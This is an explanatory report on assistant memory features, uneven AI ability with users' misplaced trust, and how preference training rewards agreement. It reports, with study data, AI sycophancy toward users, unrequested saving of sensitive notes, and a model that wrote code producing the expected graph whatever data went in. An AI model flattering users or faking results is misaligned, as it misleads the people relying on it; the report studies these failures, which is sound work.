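The interviews link a belief to a habit most clearly for the buffer. Participants also described general precautions, such as leaving out bank details and unpublished papers, removing names, or refusing to use memory, but the study doesn't show which beliefs led to which precautions. It also cannot show how common each belief is, because its sample was small (18 people), young and mostly highly educated.

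### What ChatGPT had stored

A user who knows that an assistant saves notes may still assume that it saves what she asks it to. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked this against real accounts in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds on them. Eighty regular ChatGPT users, recruited through a website for paid research participants, requested their data and donated it. Only 65 of them had any memory entries, with 2,050 entries in total, or about 32 each.

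The researchers searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "note that" and "save". They found an explicit request in 84 cases, or 4%. ChatGPT had created the other 96% without one. The true share of requests may be somewhat higher, because the search terms listed in the paper are English and more than half of the donors lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. But even if there were several times as many requests, ChatGPT would still have created most entries without one.

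GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then labelled the contents. It found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of entries and data from the law's specially protected categories, most often health, in 7%. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information such as health details unless the user asked. The percentages are approximate. On a sample of 100 entries, GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators 74% of the time, while the two humans agreed with each other 88% of the time. The GDPR's definition of personal data is also so broad that, on a strict reading, it would cover almost any note attached to an identifiable person's account.

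GPT-4o labeled 52% of entries as having psychological content, and its agreement with the human annotators on this label was 93%. Most of these entries were less intimate than the word "psychological" may suggest. Nearly three quarters recorded a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. Emotions appeared in 14% of the psychological entries, or about 7% of all entries. Some of those were intimate, such as a note that the user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family.

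Most entries were faithful to what people had written. GPT-4o, now acting as a judge, rated 77% as stated or paraphrased from the user's own words, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. The judge hadn't seen uploaded files, which explains some of the low ratings. Others came from small assumptions. When one person asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. A wrong guess about music does little harm, but a similar assumption based on a question about custody law could produce a false note about someone's marriage.

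These figures describe ChatGPT's list of saved memories at the time the donors requested their data. The 2026 system relies on a summary that it updates in the background, and it may store a different mix of information.

### How stored notes change answers

An accurate note can still make an answer worse. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models a system prompt containing between 4 and 16 statements about an invented user, followed by a question. In 200 cases, some of the statements came from an unrelated part of the user's life, and the researchers tested whether these leaked into the answer, as the divorce leaked into the email. Another 200 cases tested for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. They paired the user's recorded beliefs or traits with a question that had an objective answer. A further 100 questions could only be answered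 well by using the stored facts, so a model that ignored memory would fail them.

A judge model scored the replies. Each model answered each leakage and sycophancy question three times, and a single bad reply counted as a failure on that question. By this rule, the median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97.8% for sycophancy.

| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use a needed memory |
|---|---|---|---|
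| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 100% | 5% |

These numbers are much higher than the chance that an ordinary reply goes wrong. If a model fails at least once in three tries on 53% of questions, its failure rate for single replies is between 22% and 53%, depending on how evenly the failures are spread across questions. The questions were also unusually hard, because Pulipaka and colleagues generated them with a search that favoured combinations of memories and questions on which test models failed. They then had people check that the results were realistic.

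When the researchers replaced the memories with ones from other cases, leakage failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12. Removing the memories also reduced sycophancy substantially. The original memories therefore caused much of both problems, though the models were still somewhat sycophantic without them.

Filtering memories can reduce leakage and sycophancy, but it can also withhold memories the model needs. Pulipaka and colleagues passed a memory to the model only if its cosine similarity to the question exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.6 cut average leakage from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. It also raised failures on questions that needed a memory from 20% to 97%, so the model effectively had almost no memory. Using a second language model to choose the relevant memories raised these failures only to 27% and cut leakage to 31%. Sycophancy hardly changed,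 since a user's opinion about a subject is relevant to a question about that subject.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, asked whether memory software does more harm than the earlier conversation would by itself. For each of 598 multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and everyday morality, they simulated a short conversation in which a user expressed a misconception pointing to a wrong answer. A model then answered the question with no earlier conversation, with the whole conversation in its context, or with notes that one of three commercial memory services had extracted from it. They measured sycophancy as the share of initially correct answers that switched to the one the misconception favoured.

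On the moral questions, that share was 5.7% for GPT-5.2 when it had the whole conversation. It rose to 18.1% with notes from the service Zep, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0. On science and medicine, the share was far lower, at 1.1% with the whole conversation and between 2.6% and 3.7% with the notes.

One possible explanation for the large effect on moral questions is that a model given a note about a user's moral views treats the question as being about what follows from those views. When Bensal and colleagues added a warning that memories might be opinions or misconceptions, the rate for Mem0 fell from 41.0% to 26.5%. Some of the effect therefore seems to depend on how the model interprets the notes, although most of it remained after the warning.

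In some of the simulated conversations the assistant supported the user's misconception, and in others it pushed back. With Mem0 this made almost no difference to later answers to the moral questions (43.7% and 42.1%), apparently because Mem0 extracts what the user said and drops the assistant's objection. Zep seems to retain more of the assistant's side, and its rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7% when the assistant pushed back.

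The effect was much larger when the simulated user accepted the correction. The rate on moral questions then fell from 42.1% to 6.9% with Mem0, from 31.0% to 5.8% with MemOS and from 15.7% to 6.3% with Zep. This suggests that users can benefit from saying in the chat that they have changed their minds, because "I was wrong about that" may reach the memory store even when the argument that persuaded them does not.

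Stored beliefs also made answers more accurate when the user was right. When a model had first answered a moral question wrongly, notes from a user with the correct view led it to the right answer in 72–87% of cases. The danger therefore depends on what the user believes, and memory is likely to help well-informed users more than misinformed ones.

Bensal and colleagues tested memory services that companies build into other products, using invented conversations, so their rates don't transfer to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. They reduced the problem by replacing Mem0's notes with a prose summary of both sides of the conversation. This lowered sycophancy on the moral questions to 12.8%, while accuracy on a separate recall test rose slightly, from 73.6% to 75.7%. The summaries had no way to resolve accumulating contradictions, so the researchers don't recommend them as a finished replacement.

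### Companions and the April 2025 upgrade

Memory can also affect how people relate to a chatbot they use for company. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI. Many first shared basic facts about themselves, then disclosed more as the companion came to seem more human. Several said that its memory of past conversations, emotional tone and constant presence made the relationship feel meaningful, and some shared more than they had intended. One participant was more careful with ChatGPT, calling it a "very intelligent box".

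Participants worried that the company would collect too much, but several worried more that it would lose their conversations, which they saw as the foundation of the relationship. The usual privacy advice addresses the opposite worry. Someone attached to an AI companion may feel that deleting its memory damages the companion, so a delete button gives her less practical control than it gives a user who wants her divorce forgotten.

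Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, found that companion users also object when the companion brings up a memory at the wrong moment. Eight of their 14 interviews focused on memory. One participant liked it when her companion asked whether the jasmine she had prepared last time had dried yet. But she disliked being asked if she was okay while she was happily singing karaoke, two days after a low mood. Another asked for something iced and got a reminder to avoid cold drinks, based on a preference she no longer held that day. A third started a new conversation to keep a personal problem out of it, but the companion brought the problem up anyway.

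Guo and colleagues separate three permissions that products tend to merge: to keep a fact, to use it in a particular reply, and to mention it openly. The user with the quarterly report might be glad for an assistant to consider the divorce when planning her week but not want it mentioned in an email. The researchers wrote a prompt telling a model to check each stored fact for validity, permission, value, timing and scope before using it. Two AI judges preferred the resulting replies by margins of 15 and 23 percentage points over 400 comparisons, though results varied by model and no human users rated the replies. The prompt also leaves every stored fact in the context, so it can make a model less likely to use a fact but can't prevent it.

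Interviews like these cannot isolate the effect of memory on disclosure, because a companion that remembers is usually also friendly, patient and available at night. The same problem arises in arguments about ChatGPT's memory upgrade, where more is at stake. The title of a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* (2025), gives the date of the upgrade as 10 April 2025. Search Engine Journal reported that users now had one setting for the original saved memories and another for a new system that drew on their chat history.

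Some accounts of people who developed delusional beliefs during long exchanges with ChatGPT have blamed the chat-history memory upgrade. The suspicion is reasonable because, without this feature, someone who has spent a week building a grand theory with the assistant can open a new chat and get an answer from a model with little or no record of the theory. When the feature is on, the new chat may begin with text in which both sides already treat the theory as true.

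But later that month OpenAI also released a more flattering version of the model behind ChatGPT. A user who noticed in the last days of April that the assistant had become more enthusiastic about her ideas might have received both changes, and either could explain the enthusiasm. Her transcript wouldn't show which one was responsible, because it doesn't include all the text that the software added to the context. The causation may also be reversed, since a person whose beliefs are becoming more extreme may talk to the assistant more, which gives the software more to remember.

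To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare similar people using the same model with memory on and off. Pulipaka et al. and Bensal et al. held the model fixed and found that memory by itself increased agreement with the user, which makes memory a plausible contributor. However, they measured answers given to invented users, which is very different from measuring how a person's beliefs change over several weeks.

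### What a user can view, correct and delete

Memory saves effort, and it is getting more accurate. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that, in OpenAI's internal tests, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy as time passes from 52.2% to 75.1%. With memory like this, a request such as "Redo the report as we discussed" might well work. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and about a quarter of the answers that depended on keeping up with time were still wrong. The user has to notice these errors, because usually only she knows whether a remembered fact, such as a pending divorce, is still true.

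ChatGPT gives her a summary of what it remembers, which she can read and correct. OpenAI says the summary is high-level and may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use. Below some replies, a panel called Sources lists past chats, memories, files or emails that contributed to the reply, though it may not list every factor. The panel partly addresses one participant's complaint in the 18 interviews that ChatGPT showed when it updated a memory but never which memory it had used. In the email to the manager, the phrase about home would give her a reason to check the panel. If the note had only made the draft more apologetic, she would probably never open it.

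The older list of separate entries was easier to inspect because each entry was a single claim that the user could check and delete. However, Thurrott quotes OpenAI as saying that saved memories often became stale and could contradict one another. A summary that updates itself saves users this upkeep but changes without their approval. Several of the 18 interviewees wanted to approve additions or to see a warning when a new memory would replace an old one. Such prompts would give them more control, but only while they kept reading them.

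The difference between a chat and a memory matters most when she deletes one of them. A saved note about the divorce survives if she deletes the March chat, because the software stores it separately. If she deletes only the note, ChatGPT can still draw on the chat when chat-history memory is on. OpenAI tells users to delete both, and to check the summary, archived chats, library files and connected apps. If her Gmail account is connected, ChatGPT can also draw on the lawyer's messages. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

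Other controls do less than their names suggest. "Don't mention this again" reduces later references to a fact but leaves its source in place. Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats, and if a user turns it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from them. One of the 18 interviewees doubted that deleting a memory in the app removed it from the company's database, and a participant in Chiu and Foote's study assumed that the provider would keep a copy. Users can't verify deletion themselves.

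Dash and colleagues suggest rewording a request before anything reaches the store, so that it no longer describes the user. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In their tests, more than 94% of model-written rewordings prevented the sensitive information from being attributed to the user. This works for general questions but not for those that depend on the user's circumstances, as when the user had to explain in March why Tuesday was taken.

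She can also check whether memory affected a response by sending the same request in a chat without it. In ChatGPT, she can do this by starting a temporary chat and choosing "Unpersonalized". Temporary chats can now use memory, but OpenAI said they wouldn't when it introduced the feature, so a user who learned the earlier rule may run the comparison with memory still on. The unpersonalized setting also leaves out her custom instructions and plugins, so a difference between the responses could come from those instead of memory.

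Comparing one reply with memory to one without is not enough, because the model samples its words and two replies would differ anyway. Suppose she asks three times with memory and three times without, and trouble at home appears in all three drafts written with memory and in none of the others. If memory made no difference, a split this clean would occur at most one time in 20. For a short email, reading the draft before sending it is quicker. The comparison is more useful when she asks for advice, such as whether to take a job in another city, because a stored note could influence the recommendation without appearing in the text.

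## Uneven ability: why success on one task misleads about the next

An AI assistant can write a good quarterly report and still add up the columns wrongly. Users don't expect this, because in people the two abilities go together. A colleague who can explain why sales fell learned to add years earlier, so his explanation is good evidence that he can handle the sums. People reason about machines in the same way. In the experiment behind *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

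### Why the order of difficulty differs

People tend to find a task hard when it takes years of study or strains their memory and attention. Schools teach skills in an order that reflects this, with later skills building on earlier ones. Pre-training largely lacks such an order. The corpus mixes primary-school worksheets with research papers, and training improves whichever predictions lower the average prediction error.

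Suppose one token in 100,000 is a digit in a long sum, and the model guesses it by giving each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. The penalty on that token is −log 0.1, or about 2.3, but this adds only 0.000023 to the average penalty per token over the corpus. Cutting the average penalty on ordinary words by 0.001 would lower that overall average by over 40 times as much as learning to add would. A model can therefore become fluent in business prose while its arithmetic stays poor.

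Tokens cause another mismatch. A child who can read "strawberry" can count its letters, but the model may receive the word as two or three pieces, called tokens. To count the letters, it must have learned how each token is spelled, which ordinary text seldom states.

Post-training on tasks with checkable answers makes a model's abilities differ even more from what people would expect based on which tasks they find easy or hard. In a common method, the model attempts a problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, none scores better than the others, so training has nothing to reinforce. Ability therefore grows on tasks where a program can check the answer and the model already succeeds some of the time. The method works well for a competition mathematics problem with a single number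 as its answer, but poorly for judging whether an email will annoy a manager, which most office workers find easier.

Researchers call this uneven ability a "jagged frontier". Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, give the example of systems that can summarise vast amounts of text and use dozens of languages, yet can fail to count the letters in a common word or answer a rephrased riddle.

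### The human generalization function

Nobody can test an assistant on every question before using it, so people try a few and infer how it will do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this inference the human generalization function. They write it as b(x | x′, f), the probability a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to another question, x′.

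To measure the function, they ran an online survey. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The survey produced 18,972 examples. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks and ranged from law and business to reasoning puzzles.

In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most pairs didn't change respondents' views of the model. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for instance, shouldn't alter anyone's view of a model's arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and showed respondents more of those. On a separate set of 492 pairs, BERT's predictions scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A baseline given only whether the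 model had answered the earlier question correctly scored 0.60. So respondents' inferences are fairly predictable from the text of the questions, which suggests that people share ideas about which abilities belong together.

BERT also predicted that people would react more to failure than to success. Its average predicted probability of a change in belief was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour would barely affect people's confidence about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer would lower it, which is a sensible inference to make about a human student.

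Such inferences went wrong with Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023. It correctly calculated a household's marginal propensity to consume but failed a short exercise in adding and multiplying small numbers. It correctly answered a question about players swapping positions in a football match, then got an almost identically worded question wrong. It correctly identified what Hume thought morality rested on, but not whether the clearly wrong act was stabbing someone in the heart or taking away a son's games for skipping school. In each case, respondents who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

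### Sixty sums and forty calculus questions

Beliefs like these affect which questions a model receives. Let t(x, f(x)) be 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let h(x|f) be the share of a user's questions to the model that consists of x. Vafa and colleagues define the model's deployed performance as

Σₓ h(x|f) t(x, f(x)).

An ordinary benchmark tests every model on the same questions, so a model that can answer everything its predecessor could, and more, cannot score lower. Its performance in deployment can still be worse, because users may respond to the better model by asking it different questions.

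Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models that both answer all arithmetic questions correctly. Model 1 can do nothing else. Model 2 can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Suppose a user works out that Model 1 can only do arithmetic and asks it 60 arithmetic questions. It gets them all right. The same user tries Model 2 on some multivariable calculus, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and asks it 60 arithmetic questions and 20 of each kind of calculus. It gets the 20 single-variable questions wrong and the other 80 right.

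By the formula, deployed performance falls from 1 to 0.8. But she also has 20 more correct answers than before, so whether she is worse off depends on how much harm an error does. If one error cancels out c correct answers, Model 1 is worth 60 to her and Model 2 is worth 80 − 20c. The more capable model is therefore worse for her whenever c exceeds 1, and at c = 3 it is worth only 20. If she had known about the gap in Model 2's abilities, she would have left out the single-variable questions and got 80 correct answers with no errors.

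The same c determines how confident she should be before asking. A question is worth asking when b exceeds (1 − b)c, which means b must exceed c/(1 + c). She needs more than 50% confidence if an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, and more than 99% if the harm is 99 times the good.

Vafa and colleagues used these thresholds to score eight models, all now outdated. For each question a model got right, they added people's estimated belief in the model to its score. For each question it got wrong, they added people's doubt, multiplied by c. They then divided the total by the highest total possible for that model.

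| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which leads them to use the models too widely and get worse results when mistakes have serious consequences.

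The scores are some evidence that people were slightly less suspicious of GPT-4's errors than of Alpaca's, but they don't show that GPT-4's users were worse off overall. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would doubt a model's wrong answers, and because of the division, a model gets no credit for making fewer errors. Suppose one model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and a user trusts 60% of those wrong answers, while another gets 20 wrong and she trusts 65% of them. The second model has the worse score, but it misleads her 13 times instead of 24. The difference between GPT-4 and Alpaca was also only 0.013, from a sample of 500 question pairs, with BERT's estimates used in place of people's beliefs.

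### A bridge with uneven spans

Users could avoid relying on a model where it is unreliable if they knew where that was, but an accuracy figure doesn't show this. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) builds an economic theory around this gap in users' knowledge. He cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar.

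In the theory, tasks lie along a line, and the AI has learned the correct answers at scattered points and interpolates between them. The correct answer changes unpredictably from one task to the next, like the position of a particle in Brownian motion, so interpolation is riskier further from a known point. For a task at distances a and b from the known points on either side, the expected squared error is ab/(a + b). Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge whose planks sag between them.

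His bridge alternates between spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing walks 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the span she is standing on averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. When the known points fall at random, the gap around a user's task is, on average, exactly twice as long as the average gap.

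The expected squared error averages one sixth of the span's length, so it is about 0.83 for a 5-metre span and 1.13 for a 6.8-metre one. If the user can tolerate an average error of up to 1, an evaluator who tests every span equally would wrongly tell her that the AI is good enough. How much this matters for real benchmarks depends on how their designers choose questions, which the theory cannot predict. A benchmark that sampled tasks in proportion to actual use would not have this flaw.

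The user would be much better off if she could see the pylons. At a tolerance of 1, every point on the short span is safe, and so are about 1.2 metres at each end of the long one. She could gain from the AI by using it for about 43% of her tasks and doing the rest herself, whereas using it for everything would be a net loss.

She has to find out where the assistant is reliable by trying tasks and checking the results. Gans models this as learning a map of reliability, in which she also learns something about similar tasks from each check. He assumes that she always tests where she is least certain, and derives an upper bound on the uncertainty that remains. With quite rough variation in reliability, and leaving aside slower-growing terms, halving the bound takes about four times as many checks if tasks differ in one way and about 64 times as many if they differ in five. Gans calls this a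 speed limit on mastery, although an upper bound on uncertainty guarantees only a minimum pace of learning. It is still plausible that a user who reformats the same sales table every month can learn where the assistant fails far sooner than one who asks it about anything that comes up.

Few people test an AI on the tasks they are least certain about, because an error there might hurt them. If a user checks results only on tasks she already trusts the AI with, she learns nothing about the others. Gans shows that improvements can then go unnoticed indefinitely, which he calls the abstention trap. An update might fix an AI's errors in single-variable calculus, but a user who stopped asking about it after 20 wrong answers would never find out. He assumes in his derivation that updates never make the AI worse at anything. If they can, the user also needs to recheck the tasks she trusts it with.

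### Errors on easy diagrams

A common claim is that people lose all trust in a machine once they see it fail at a simple task. Some research points this way. Anthis and colleagues cite experiments by Papenmeier and others and by Raux and Dreyfuss, in which people judged a system less accurate when its errors fell on easy tasks.

People give AI easy tasks more often than they expect to. In an experiment reported in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody predicted that they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but up to 54% did. More than 21% used it to work out what day comes two days after Monday.

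Anthis and colleagues tested whether errors on easy tasks reduce people's use of an AI tool as well as their confidence in it. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, depending on the group, and the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, for which they would write the descriptions themselves. They earned $0.50 for each successful diagram. For each task, the software drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, a participant who doesn't mind risk does best by bidding exactly what she thinks using the tool is worth, so a bid of $0.25 implies that she expects the tool to succeed half the time.

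More errors led to lower bids, which averaged $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids didn't differ significantly between participants who saw errors on simple diagrams ($0.23 on average) and those who saw errors on complex ones ($0.25). That difference didn't grow significantly with the number of errors.

This result is evidence against a collapse of trust, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. Anthis and colleagues designed the study to detect a difference of about five cents. Their estimate, a little over one cent, is compatible with anything from no effect to about three cents, roughly as much as two additional errors lowered bids. Errors of any kind also had little effect on bids. The chance of success implied by the bids was 54% in the group that saw 10% of attempts fail, and only dropped to 42% in the group that saw 50% fail. Participants may have been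 cautious with their money or unsure of their own descriptions, so a bid is an imperfect measure of trust in the tool.

However, participants also completed a questionnaire before and after the experiment, rating how useful they expected AI to be. Errors on simple diagrams lowered these ratings more than errors on complex ones did, though the evidence is borderline (p = 0.036 one-sided, or about 0.07 two-sided). This result fits Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance, since an error on a simple diagram may make people think less of AI without changing what they will pay to use it.

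Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, however, those who saw AI fail at five simple diagrams bid less than those who saw it fail at five complex ones. Anthis and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it. People who follow AI may not have reacted because they had already heard that it fails at odd things.

Anthis and colleagues explain the main result by distinguishing two properties of the frontier between what a tool can and can't do. Alignment is how well the frontier matches the user's prior expectations, and clarity is how certain the user is about where it lies. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at conversation, but people readily rely on it because they know exactly what it does. In the experiment, both patterns of error followed the complexity of the diagram, which anyone could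 see, so participants who found failures on simple diagrams strange could still learn the pattern quickly.

If this explanation is right, odd errors do the most damage when users can't tell what causes them. The experiment didn't test this, because it had no condition in which the pattern was hard to see. Anthis and colleagues propose one where failures would depend on something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in the labels. Chat assistants are often closer to that condition. For example, Llama-2's two football questions looked almost the same.

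### What long-term users conclude

Regular users have far more than ten diagrams to learn from. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* draws on hour-long interviews with 36 graduate students at a US university in mid-2025, 35 of whom used language models. Of the students, 35 were familiar with made-up output, and 25 described a loss of trust. Most kept using the tool, but 31 checked its output against other sources, and 22 stopped using it for some tasks but not others. One student stopped asking for research papers after receiving fake ones and finding that sifting through them took at least as long as searching without help.

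This resembles the map of reliability in Gans's theory, and it is better than a single level of trust for everything. The interviews can't show whether the map was accurate. Students also drew some boundaries for reasons other than reliability, such as protecting their privacy or doing the thinking themselves. The student who stopped asking for papers may be in the abstention trap, unable to discover whether a newer assistant finds real ones without asking again.

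Other errors were missing from the map because the output looked correct. One student asked for statistical code and accepted a graph it produced, then noticed that the graph stayed the same whatever data went in, because the model had written a function that generated the expected result. By then the student had relied on such code so heavily that even setting up a basic data table had become difficult. A user in that position will find it hard to notice the next error.

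The students did not settle on one view of the model. One described it as a mathematical framework that can't be trusted, but also thanked it and felt obliged to be kind to it. The researchers argue that switching between views helps people tolerate a tool that keeps failing them, and that each new kind of failure makes them reconsider what to use it for. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which followed users over three waves of surveys, raises the possibility that participants came to rely too much on AI for complex technical tasks, trusting it beyond what they could verify. Both studies rely largely on self-reports. They suggest that users learn from experience to be wary of the failures they can see, which are not necessarily the ones that matter most.

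### Do better models remove the problem?

Much of the evidence about uneven ability comes from models that companies have since replaced. Many of the old failures, such as errors in adding a column or counting letters, can also be avoided if the assistant writes and runs a short program. But an assistant that can do this may sometimes answer directly instead. Two totals that look the same on the screen may then differ in reliability, and the user has to look for signs that the assistant ran a program.

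More recent results show uneven improvement. In the retest by Laban's team, newer models still did worse when instructions arrived in pieces, but some lost much less on Python tasks. Programs are easy to check automatically, so training on checked tasks may explain part of the difference, but the retest doesn't establish this. In the memory tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-5.2 was far better at keeping irrelevant personal facts out of its answers than at avoiding sycophancy. A user who noticed that it left her divorce out of unrelated answers would learn little about whether it would contradict her.

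Gans offers a theoretical reason for unevenness to persist as AI systems improve. Doubling the number of pylons shrinks the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but someone crossing still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones. Errors are smaller everywhere, but their relative distribution is the same. Smaller errors may be enough if the use stays the same, since the improved bridge is safe at every point at the tolerance of 1 used earlier. The problem returns if the user then brings tasks that tolerate only half as much error, such as figures for the auditors instead of a draft for her manager.

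The persistence also follows from assuming that additional knowledge doesn't change the relative sizes of the gaps. But developers can target known weaknesses, and Gans shows that filling the longest gap helps users most. His theory also covers reasoning modes, in which a model does more computation before answering. In one version, reasoning reduces an expected error of v to vs/(v + s), where s is a limit that the error can't exceed. With s = 1, an error of 0.2 falls to 0.17 and an error of 4 falls to 0.8, so the larger error goes from 20 times the smaller one to about 5 times. If reasoning instead cut every error by the same proportion, the unevenness would stay the same. The theory comes with no data, so measurements are needed to tell which version is closer to current systems.

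Even if unevenness fades, users may find the remaining errors harder to anticipate because they see fewer of them. If an assistant gets one task in five wrong, a user has a 99% chance of seeing at least one error in 20 tasks. If it gets one in 200 wrong, the chance is about 10%, so she will probably have no example to suggest where an error might occur. The scores from Vafa and colleagues are weak evidence for this, since people were slightly less suspicious of GPT-4's errors than of Alpaca's.

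A user who keeps checking an AI's work benefits fully when its errors become rarer, but she may stop checking. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes people who overestimate how far a larger AI's power translates into success on their task, and who reduce their own effort and oversight as a result. Suppose an assistant makes 20 errors in 100 tasks and the user catches 18, leaving 2. Its successor makes only 2 errors in 100 tasks, so she stops checking, and 2 errors still get through.

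A general warning that AI can make mistakes doesn't solve this problem, because it lowers trust in the assistant's grammar as much as in its arithmetic. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) argues that people in high-stakes settings need to recognise when a system is more or less reliable and adapt accordingly, which changing their average trust doesn't achieve.

The user can test the assistant on a recurring task, such as totalling the sales columns, by giving it past reports whose totals she already knows. Thirty correct totals in a row would be unlikely if the error rate were above about 10%, but quite possible at 5%, so the test can justify using the assistant for a draft but not for the accounts. She would need to repeat the test when the company changes the model. Colleagues who use the same assistant can pool their results, since copies of a model share its weaknesses.

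## Training on human approval and the trust that agreement earns

A user can check an assistant's sums against past reports because she knows the correct totals, but she can't check its opinions this way. Suppose she believes that sales fell because a supplier delivered late. She asks the assistant whether this explanation holds up, and it replies that her analysis is convincing. This should reassure her less if the assistant would have said the same had she been wrong. Whether it would have depends partly on which replies people preferred during post-training.

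### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Developers who train on human preferences usually start by collecting comparisons. A rater reads a request and two replies, a and b, and picks the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, a second model that gives each reply a score r, so that the scores predict the raters' choices:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same number to both changes nothing.

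Next, the developers adjust the assistant's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. They also hold the model near its starting point, because the reward model becomes unreliable on text unlike the replies it learned from. In the standard method, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out before proposing a simpler one, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

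Here π₀ is the starting model's distribution over replies, π is the trained model's, and KL measures how far the second has moved from the first. A larger β holds the model more tightly. The best possible π has an exact form:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β).

This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A simpler method is designed to reach the same optimum without a separate reward model.

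Suppose two replies to the user differ only in that one endorses her explanation and the other points out that sales began to fall before the delivery was late. If raters choose the agreeable reply 55% of the time, the reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. A model that started with even odds would then give the agreeable reply about 88% of the time.

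The result depends heavily on β. At β = 1 the same model would agree 55% of the time, as often as the raters preferred agreement, and at β = 0.05 it would agree 98% of the time. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. A model that initially agreed in 1% of cases would agree in about 7% after training with β = 0.1.

These illustrative figures assume that raters' choices follow the formula, that the reward model has learned those choices perfectly, that training reaches the optimum, and that nothing else affects the reward. If the correcting reply earned an extra 0.20 for accuracy, the gap would disappear and the odds would stay even.

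### Do raters prefer agreement?

In an early test, reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies from a public preference dataset using 23 features, such as whether a reply was truthful or matched the user's beliefs. They used these features to predict which reply the human rater had chosen. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, and raters also favoured truthful replies. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

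A reply can agree with the user because the user is right, and there is nothing wrong with rewarding that. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore graded both how agreeable each reply was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They examined three datasets. HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues had also used, comes from paid workers who imagined they had written the request. Chatbot Arena comes from people comparing answers to their own questions, and Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries.

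| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

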